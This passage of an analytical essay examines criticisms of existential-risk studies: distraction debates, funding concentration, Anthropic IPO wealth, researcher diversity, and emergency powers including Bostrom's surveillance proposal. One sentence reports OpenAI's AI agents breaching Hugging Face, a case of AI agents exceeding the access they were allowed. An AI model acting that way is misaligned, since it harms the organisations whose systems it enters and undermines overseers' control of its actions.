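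The reasons for the surge complicate the economic complaint, because a belief that critics associate with neglect of the poor helped move money towards them. Coefficient Giving is spending more mainly because it expects more donors to arrive in the next few years and wants good programs to be large enough to use their money. But it also thinks advanced AI may come soon and, if all goes well, make the world so much richer that fewer people will need this kind of help, which is a reason to spend the health budget faster.

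Although both budgets have grown, spending on one may still reduce spending on the other. Coefficient Giving's chief executive acknowledges "some zero-sum budget decisions". The funder's current standard for health grants is roughly one year of healthy life for every $100. At that rate, the $600 million spent on catastrophic risks in 2025 would have saved about six million years of healthy life if it had gone to health instead. The real loss is unknown but was probably smaller, because good programs can't absorb unlimited money and some donors would not have given to health at all.

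Spending totals can't settle this question, and they are easy to misread. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), an update of the earlier tally, initially suggested that AI funding was displacing global health funding, but withdrew some of its conclusions after readers supplied missing grants. It would be more informative to ask large donors what they would have funded if they had never heard of existential risk.

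### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price quotes and disputes this line. Critics who agree with the editors fear that talk of extinction will push biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs out of the news, and that AI companies will welcome this.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about either its present harms or its benefits, and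 a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about extinction differed from the control group's. Because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, they corrected for the chance that some would appear true by luck.

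| Rating | Experiment | Difference | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
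| | Third | +0.11 | No |

The drop of 0.42 is the only result in the table that looks like distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the third experiment. That experiment's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which would rule out a drop as large as 0.42. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Extinction headlines increased worry about extinction but did not reliably reduce worry about other harms.

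That is good evidence of how one set of headlines affects readers. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and a reader can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas a legislature has limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. It leaves open how extinction warnings affect political agendas, funding, regulation and the choice of experts. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

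In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the critics' case as a claim that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

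Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the critics. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries too, usually by playing risks down. And in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that fears of distraction may be overstated, but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a regulator who cares most about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which might do nothing to prevent a takeover by AI.

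The California example is evidence against the critics, who would have predicted the reverse. But politicians who still act on present harms might have done more if extinction had drawn less attention. ChatGPT made people more worried about every kind of harm from AI, so attention to bias could have risen, but by less than attention to extinction. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. A better test would follow particular committees or newsrooms and check whether each new warning about extinction took time and space from present harms or from unrelated subjects.

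Warnings about extinction don't hold public attention well enough to distract much from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include staff of advocacy groups, argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilize the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. So even campaigners who care only about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

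Concern for extinction may be a more serious distraction when it comes to climate change. Torres quotes Jaan Tallinn as saying that climate change won't be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario", and Peter Thiel as saying in 2014 that people spend far too much time thinking about climate change and far too little thinking about AI. Balwit replies that one can doubt that warming will end humanity and still work hard to stop it. When Balwit wrote, philanthropists gave $5–9 billion a year to climate causes, while nuclear security had no major funder.

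Those figures make it unlikely that longtermists have taken much money from climate work. But saying that climate change is "not an existential risk" is a technical statement that sounds like "not very serious", so a billionaire who wants to ignore emissions can repeat it without saying anything false.

### Who survives and who pays

A catastrophe that doesn't cause human extinction can still kill most of the people in some countries. Suppose one country grows 300 units of grain, of which its people eat 100 and its livestock the rest. Another grows 80 units, imports 20 and eats all 100. A distant nuclear war then darkens the sky and cuts harvests everywhere by 60%. The first country still has 120 units and can feed everyone if it gives up most of its meat. The second has 32, and if the first bans exports, two-thirds of the second country's people have nothing to eat.

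Someone who wants only to preserve the species may be satisfied if the first country survives, while someone who wants to prevent deaths would store grain in the second. Both could support the same treaty to prevent the war, but they would prepare for the war differently.

Refuges show the difference most clearly. Rich people already have their own. Torres mentions Thiel's retreat in New Zealand and Richard Branson's hurricane-proof island, and quotes the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who says more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have bought "apocalypse insurance", such as an underground bunker. A public refuge would be fairer only if its planners chose the occupants fairly. If its purpose is to restart civilization, they will want young, healthy people with useful skills. A lottery would also admit the old and the disabled, who have just as much reason to want to live. Either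 way, nearly everyone who paid for the refuge would die outside it.

Prevention can also burden people who did little to create the danger. A poor country that gives up cheap fuel is helping to solve a problem caused mostly by other countries' emissions. Poor people also suffer if rich countries do too little. Torres cites an estimate that climate change could displace 18 million people in Bangladesh by 2050. If slowing AI also slows medical progress, as Bostrom fears, people who are already ill would lose the most.

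Defenders of the field can reply that the poorest often gain the most from preventing global disasters. In the grain example, nearly all the people a peace treaty would save live in the poorer country. Balwit notes that work on pandemics and on food security in catastrophes also helps with smaller disasters, and that many longtermists who study biological threats worked on Covid-19. The reply is convincing for famines, wars and ordinary pandemics. It is less convincing for a danger that would kill everyone, because the rich would gain just as much from preventing it. It is also less convincing for measures such as vaccines if rich countries buy up the first doses.

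A program that helps the poor a great deal may still not be the best way to help them. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package cut the chance of losing five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. If each person saved gained forty healthy years, the package would cost $2,000 per year of healthy life. On Shulman and Thornley's best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, it would cost $400. Both figures pass their cost-benefit test, but Coefficient Giving's standard for health grants is $100. A donor who counts only people alive today should therefore prefer health programs to the package as a whole and, even on the more favorable estimate, fund only those parts of it that are at least four times as cost-effective as the average.

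## Who pays for the research and who does it

Donors who compare health programs with extinction research also decide, in effect, who can afford to study extinction. Cremer and Kemp point out that existential-risk studies depends unusually heavily on billionaires and millionaires, and that most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. The narrow range of donors and the narrow range of researchers are separate problems, because widening one would not necessarily widen the other.

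### The donors

By December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million to work on global catastrophic risks. AI received 59% of the $332 million, although not all of those grants concerned existential risk. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded Open Philanthropy. A single grant could create or sustain an organization. A $55 million grant set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, and Bostrom's Oxford institute received more than $14 million in all. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million and joined the Cambridge center's advisory board.

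In 2022 the field briefly had another very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid for a "Future Fund" that had committed about $160 million by September. FTX's collapse in November significantly disrupted funding for effective altruism and AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

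In 2025, effective altruist funders spent roughly $600 million on catastrophic risks, about $500 million of which came from Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving. Despite this concentration, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports one charity director's view that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

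The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, closed in April 2024. Its staff blamed the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which they said had stopped them from raising money or hiring since 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining contracts. A host university can therefore have more power over a research group than the group's donors do, so moving research into universities may not protect unpopular ideas.

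Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and announced that it wanted to help more donors find good projects (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Outside donors had already given more than $300 million on its advice, mostly to global health, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. More donors would make the field less vulnerable to another collapse like FTX's. But they would do less to widen the range of ideas if they all took the same advice, because a researcher whom the adviser considered unpromising would still have no other source of funding. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said he does not expect the organization to become overwhelmingly dominant.

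The field's biggest funder now gives much more to health than to preventing extinction. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would extend a funding increase that had looked like a one-off in July. They have now committed $4.5 billion over three years to GiveWell's programs, including $2 billion for extra work on malaria.

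Governments have also started to fund this research, mainly work on AI. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. RAND wrote its assessment of catastrophic risks because the US Congress had required one. Public money makes researchers less dependent on billionaires, but officials have preferences too, and may care more about threats to their own country than about a famine abroad.

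### Wealth from AI companies

The AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes how much of this wealth could go to charity.

| Source | Estimated value | Share price used | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $87.64 | When it will pay out |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | About $95 | When most employees can sell or give them |
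| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53 billion | About $95 | The same |
| Pledges by the seven co-founders | $112 billion | $83 | Amounts, timing and recipients, since the pledges are not legally binding |

Without the co-founders' pledges, the total was about $156 billion on the first day of trading and $144 billion four days later. That $12 billion drop is twenty times what the movement's funders spent on catastrophic risks in 2025. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to such risks, and charities for the poor and for animals are hoping for it too. But 1% of the $144 billion would be more than twice the 2025 spending.

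This wealth gives some of the field's donors a financial interest in the industry whose dangers the field studies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally. Coefficient Giving also has its own AI and biosecurity investments, and has promised future equity from them to buy malaria nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). These are serious safeguards against private gain, but they don't remove every conflict of interest, since a charity that expects money from AI shares still receives more when the shares rise.

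In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) describes a case where a funder's investments could matter. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, investigated a breach of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose founders had invested in OpenAI's competitor. Nothing suggests that this connection affected the investigation, but an outsider would want to know about it before reading the results.

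Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to the field if AI companies lost most of their value, and suspects that both Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have a lot invested in AI. A person Chen consulted suggested that losing this funding might not matter much, because AI-safety money would also be worth less then. That is plausible for AI, which would presumably be advancing more slowly, but people who work on pandemics or nuclear war would lose the same donors while facing the same dangers.

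Critics disagree about what is wrong with the ties between effective altruism and Anthropic. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and fears that its shares will make a movement Torres considers harmful far richer and help spread its ideas. Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, thinks effective altruism has probably reduced the danger from AI on balance, though he is very unsure. He objects to how entangled the movement, and Open Philanthropy in particular, became with Anthropic, and worries that the money has brought people who should be restraining AI companies too close to one of them.

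### How donors can bias research without giving orders

A donor can affect what a field finds without asking anyone to change a result, most obviously by choosing which topics to fund. In 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to start ambitious AI-safety projects on problems "that no one owns". That may be an excellent use of money, but the invitation doesn't cover similar projects on soil erosion.

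Funding does not fully explain which topics researchers study, however. Jehn and colleagues found that climate change was a close second to AI in number of publications, although AI received most of the money that Cremer and Kemp listed. Events also influence researchers' choices. In 2020, the number of new papers on pandemics rose while the number on every other topic fell or stayed the same. But Jehn and colleagues' count misses many papers on AI safety, so it probably understates the donors' influence.

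Hiring can have a larger and less noticeable effect. Suppose a hundred equally able graduates want to join the field. Half think AI is the greatest danger, and half think climate change is. A donor pays for twelve jobs, ten on AI and two on climate, and each goes to someone who considers that topic the greatest danger. Ten years later, a survey finds that five in six of the field's experts put AI first. They are all sincere, but their agreement is evidence of little more than the donor's initial belief.

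Money also affects which ideas the public hears about. Torres reports, citing someone at a public relations firm, that MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote *What We Owe the Future*, a sum few academic critics could afford.

Finally, researchers may keep quiet because they expect donors to dislike their views. Even if they are wrong about the donors, the effect on the field is the same until somebody corrects them.

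### The dispute over publishing *Democratising Risk*

According to a forum post by Cremer, some reviewers tried to prevent the publication of the critique she wrote with Kemp, largely because they feared that it would offend important funders. The same people had insisted that the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism. The paper went through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers, about half of whom Cremer and Kemp had chosen as likely skeptics. Many reviewers disagreed politely and improved the arguments, while others accused the two of bad intentions.

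Senior scholars privately told Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that researchers who criticized effective altruism's central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," Cremer wrote, but the two considered publishing anonymously. She added that people had privately thanked the pair for making arguments they would not have dared to publish themselves.

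Several funders replied publicly under the post. MacAskill said he was sorry about what Cremer and Kemp had gone through and offered to help find money for detailed critiques of effective altruism and longtermism. Another grantmaker wrote that he would not count such criticism as a "black mark" in any funding decision. Someone from Open Philanthropy welcomed the paper and said that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp did not speak for the organization. The head of EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, was also interested in paying for critiques.

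Cremer's account is good evidence that some researchers were afraid, but much weaker evidence that donors would have punished anyone. Cremer named no one who had lost a grant, and Kemp, at least, was still at the Cambridge center in 2025. Rubi, the commenter who had criticized their arguments, asked whether the threat was real or imagined and what "tried to prevent" meant in practice. Another forum user later attributed some of the hostility to Torres's involvement in an early draft.

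The funders' promises don't settle the matter either, because they came from a few people at one time, and a junior researcher may worry more about the professor who writes references than about Open Philanthropy. Rejected applicants also seldom learn the real reason. Kemp's later career isn't evidence about people who decided to say nothing, since nobody can count unwritten papers. Another commenter on the post, using a pseudonym, believed that open disagreement would probably destroy any chance of a job or grant in the movement. An anonymous survey asking researchers what they had left out of their papers, and why, would be better evidence than any individual story.

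Rubi also raised the harder problem that funders should be able to turn down bad work, including bad criticism, but people easily mistake an argument they dislike for a bad one. Cremer's remedies included breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers and giving ordinary members of the movement more control over grants. One reader asked how anyone could break up a private foundation. Others thought that having more funders would help because a researcher who had upset one could apply to another, and because work that several independent funders turned down was more likely to be weak. Having more funders seems the most practical of the remedies, as long as they judge for themselves.

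### Evidence from medicine and tobacco

Other fields have measured the effect of sponsors directly. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that industry-funded studies reported favorable results about 27% more often than other studies. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. A sponsored trial can follow all the rules and still, for instance, compare a new drug with a weak alternative.

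The effect of funding can be much larger when researchers interpret a mixed body of evidence. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. Existential-risk studies is closer to this case than to a drug trial, because its evidence is thin and leaves a lot to judgment.

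The comparison with tobacco companies has limits. A tobacco company loses sales if people believe that smoke is dangerous, so it has a clear interest in research that finds otherwise. Donors who own AI shares would also lose money if governments banned advanced AI, yet they pay people to warn about it. If their investments bias the field, they would probably make researchers too gentle with AI companies, which is Bensinger's complaint. A donor's convictions could have the opposite effect, since someone who believes that AI may kill everyone will tend to fund people who agree.

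Researchers could copy Barnes and Bero's method to check whether authors with funding from AI investors are more likely to favor safety research over a ban. They would record who paid for each paper on AI risk and what it recommended. They could start with the list of papers that Jehn and colleagues have published.

### The movement and the field

Critics often cite figures about effective altruists as if they described existential-risk researchers. The two groups overlap, but an effective altruist may only give to malaria charities, and a climate scientist may study existential risk without having heard of effective altruism. The movement's 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, and nobody knows how well they represent all effective altruists. The table compares the respondents with the authors whom Jehn and colleagues studied.

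| | Effective altruists surveyed in 2024 | Authors in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 69% | About 75% |
| United States and Britain | 48% of respondents | About 60% of publications |
| Poorer countries | About 7% live in low- and middle-income countries | Few authors from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
| White | 75% | Not measured |
| Median age | 31 | Not measured |
| Politics | 70% left-leaning, 4.5% right-leaning | Not measured |

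About 30% of the respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. In 2017, 88.5% of respondents were white. The movement is slowly becoming more diverse in some ways. People who joined recently are more likely to be women than those who joined early, but the overall share of men has hardly changed since 2018.

Effective altruists also disagree about what to fund. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that over a third of survey respondents put climate change near the top of their priorities, while a similar share thought it should get little or no money. So it is misleading to say effective altruists as a group dismiss climate change, even though their largest funders spend little on it.

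Men make up about 85% of the field's authors on food security but close to half of those on pandemics and biotechnology, so recruiting from the life sciences might bring in more women than another philosophy fellowship would. The literature draws on economics, climate modeling, agriculture, psychology and philosophy, but Jehn and colleagues didn't count authors by discipline, so their data don't show how many are philosophers. They found that a few people write most of the papers on food security and many of those on the field's foundations, and in such a small literature one person's assumptions can have a large influence.

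### Has similarity changed the conclusions?

A field of similar people could still be right, even if diverse groups often judge better. The best evidence that specialists judge these risks differently from other forecasters comes from a 2022 tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023). The specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%. The median among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, was 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and about 0.4%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

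About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This fits the suspicion that the movement's beliefs raise its members' estimates of extinction risk, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people worried about extinction choose to study it, or the possibility that specialists know something the forecasters don't. The tournament's results can't separate these explanations. In Coleman and colleagues' survey, the median estimate among ordinary Americans was only slightly lower than the specialists'. People in the field differ more from the public in their values. Schubert and colleagues found that those who put existential risk first are far more likely than the public to think extinction uniquely bad.

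In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) surveyed about 1,500 Americans and found that white men tended to rate hazards as less risky than everybody else did. This doesn't support the idea that a field full of white men must exaggerate danger. If the same pattern holds for global disasters, a more representative field might be more worried, though perhaps about different things. Nobody seems to have tested this on the field's researchers.

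Geographic diversity alone may change little. In the movement's survey, people in different parts of the world ranked causes in much the same order, although those in Britain and the rest of Europe put somewhat more weight on AI than Americans did. This isn't surprising, because they had all joined the same movement. A fellowship in another country will probably add more new ideas if it recruits people who didn't already share the views common at Oxford.

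### Work outside Britain and the United States

Jehn and colleagues found substantial contributions from Germany, Australia and Canada. They also note that the field is hard to enter from most other countries because so few organizations work on these subjects full-time. Some newer groups are trying to change that. The ILINA Program in Nairobi has offered fellowships to African researchers, mainly on AI. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking group, helped write a plan for feeding Argentina's population if an eruption or a nuclear war blocked the sun. Argentina is a large food exporter, so whether it would keep selling grain matters to many other countries. People who know its farms and politics are better placed to answer that than a team in Cambridge.

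The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm has brought in authors from a wider range of places for its annual report. Future Earth lists three of them for 2025: Johan Rockström, who directs a climate institute in Potsdam; Fatima Denton, who directs the United Nations University's institute for natural resources in Africa; and David Obura, who heads a research organization in East Africa. All three are experts on the environment, so they broaden the field's disciplines as well as its geography. One rich man, the Swedish investor László Szombatfalvy, created the foundation.

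## Existential threats and emergency powers

Some critics fear that warnings about the end of humanity will give governments an excuse to detain people, censor newspapers or close laboratories. They draw on a theory that the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security*.

Buzan and his co-authors argue that an issue becomes a security issue when a speaker presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, and an audience accepts that the threat justifies breaking the normal rules. They call this securitization. A warning is only an attempt at securitization until the audience accepts it. The theory leaves open whether the danger is real, so a government can securitize an imaginary threat or fail to securitize a deadly one.

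All of this applies to the claim that humanity may go extinct. A scientist, a company executive or a president might make that claim. Russell and Einstein could only appeal to governments when they warned about hydrogen bombs, but a president who gives the same warning can act on it.

Existential risks threaten humanity as a whole, which has no government or army. National governments have to act for it, and each can easily recast the danger as a threat to its own country. "This technology could kill everyone" then becomes "our enemies must not get it first", which leads to very different policies.

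The audience might be voters, legislators or a few officials. In the 2023 YouGov poll, most US voters said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the pollsters didn't ask whether they would accept house searches or censorship to achieve it.

The most worrying part of the techno-utopian approach is that it could lead to exceptional measures. Governments usually justify emergency powers as temporary, and some threats, such as floods, do pass. But nobody can uninvent a method for making a pathogen, so powers adopted to guard against its use might never expire. And if the alternative is extinction, almost any measure can seem proportionate.

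### The stomp reflex

Cremer and Kemp use the term "stomp reflex" for governments' habit of using emergency powers to strengthen their authority and hide how they exercise it. They cite the Patriot Act as a recent example, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them, and it supports much of the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.

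The critics' main evidence about existential threats comes from nuclear weapons. Fear of a sudden attack led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear strike. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead. The government also built up unprecedented secrecy around the weapons. It is unclear how much this secrecy did to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but it made the military harder for citizens to control.

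Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, who said that for much of the Cold War presidents had delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons several levels down the chain of command. Delegation was no more democratic than giving the president sole authority, and it meant that more people could have started a nuclear war.

A more serious problem is that American leaders mostly feared the Soviet Union, not human extinction. The nuclear case shows what governments do when they fear an enemy with a terrible weapon. It is weaker evidence that concern for humanity as a whole leads to autocracy. Many of the scientists who had that concern wanted international control of atomic energy, and they had little influence.

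Cremer and Kemp also cite a study by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who later returned to its result in their book chapter *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (2024). The published study covers up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, with up to 1,511 observations, each for one country in a year when it had a significant natural disaster. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency and on what it gains by doing so, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. In simplified form, they estimated

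ln(deaths) = a + b × ln(people affected) + c × (ease of declaring) + d × (extra powers) + other factors

The other factors include income, population and type of government. The logarithms (ln) let them compare small disasters with large ones. They found that d was positive, meaning that disasters of similar size killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency powers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this association. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall.

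Cremer and Kemp say Bjørnskov and Voigt's study linked deaths to the number of emergency provisions a government *used*. But the study's scores measure the powers a constitution offers, and it found no significant difference between governments that had declared an emergency and those that hadn't. Bjørnskov and Voigt's explanation is that governments exploit disasters for other purposes, which fits their finding that rights suffered more in large disasters where the constitution offered more powers. However, countries with such constitutions may also differ in ways the study didn't measure, and an earthquake is a poor model for an engineered pandemic, in which restricting movement might save many lives.

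The study undermines the assumption that a government with more power will protect people better. Democracy may not be a sufficient safeguard, though Cremer and Kemp recommend democratic oversight as a remedy. In the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared emergencies over Covid-19. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, whereas in earlier emergencies they had been more likely in autocracies.

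### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Cremer and Kemp's main example of a dangerous proposal from within the field is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it.

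Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom thinks this was luck, because the physicists who discovered the chain reaction could not have known how difficult a bomb would be to make.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have widely varying motives, including a few who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly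 harmed them too. The hypothesis covers disasters well short of extinction, since "devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability, which call for different kinds of protection.

| Bostrom's example | The danger | What might protect civilization |
|---|---|---|
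| "Easy nukes" | Individuals can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| "Safe first strike" | States gain by attacking first | Strong global governance |
| "Worse global warming" | Many people each do a little harm | Enforceable international rules |
| "Surprising strangelets" | An experiment has a hidden danger | More caution, if nobody else rushes ahead |

For the first kind, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and its cameras and microphones record continuously. AI looks for suspicious behavior and alerts "freedom officers", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

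Policing on this scale would need to be almost perfect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000, so police who caught 99.9% of them would still miss eight. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

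Nick Bostrom says his vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason in favor of more surveillance and stronger global governance, but he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments. Cremer and Kemp therefore go too far when they call surveillance and preventive policing his "preferred solution". He regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might last forever. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology labs and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that people often misread him on this point.

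Cremer and Kemp have better grounds for worrying about how others will use Bostrom's paper. Bostrom discusses the case for these powers at length but says "almost nothing" about their disadvantages, because he considers them well known. His summary for policymakers states that a general defense against the first kind of black ball would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". An official who wanted such a system could quote that sentence accurately and omit everything Bostrom says about the disadvantages.

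Bostrom also argues that the surveillance system might have to exist before the dangerous invention does, since there could be only hours or days to react. He admits that a surveillance network on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and hopes that technical safeguards could prevent abuse, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve its use. This requirement would help against a single corrupt official but much less against a government that controlled all of them.

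Cremer and Kemp add that little evidence shows mass surveillance has prevented terrorism in the United States, and that armies, powerful states and large technology companies create most of the dangers in question. The same organizations would run the surveillance. Bostrom partly agrees, since he thinks stronger control at home might make dangers from states worse. His argument for freedom tags is therefore more convincing for a threat from a lone biologist than for one from a weapons program.

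### When governments fail to act

In *Existential Security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that governments should treat threats to humanity's survival as security matters, with the aim of protecting humankind rather than the nation. He thought treating these threats as questions of *national* security could make them worse.

The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the summary of Sears's dissertation, which asks why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival. Sears called this "macrosecuritization failure" and studied three cases: the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. He found that success depends mainly on whether the great powers agree. When leaders fear a rival more than the shared danger, they put national power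 first. He thought this was more likely when the balance of power was unstable, when influential groups at home favored it, and when leaders saw the threat in national terms.

Three cases can't show how often states fail, but other research also reports failures. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that none of the many attempts to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change on humanity's behalf has succeeded. They also note that scholars have generally neglected unsuccessful attempts. That neglect can make securitization look easier than it is. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that the strategic thinking of rival great powers has provided intellectual support for nuclear deterrence and obscured the case for protecting humanity as a whole.

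However, a lack of extraordinary action isn't always neglect. Governments dealt with the thinning of the ozone layer without suspending any constitution, through the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals responsible. The extraordinary action Sears wants also might not be safe. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power. No government represents humanity, so the strongest states would probably decide what humanity's security required.

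The history of the atomic bomb supports both Sears's argument and Cremer and Kemp's. Governments failed to put the bomb under international control, and the United States responded to the resulting arms race with secrecy and presidential launch authority. Governments can pay too little attention to a threat as a danger to everyone and still adopt emergency powers at home because of it.

### Blocking models and pausing research in 2026

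Most laws on advanced AI so far look like ordinary regulation, which doesn't require a state of emergency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines for those that break the rules. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident.

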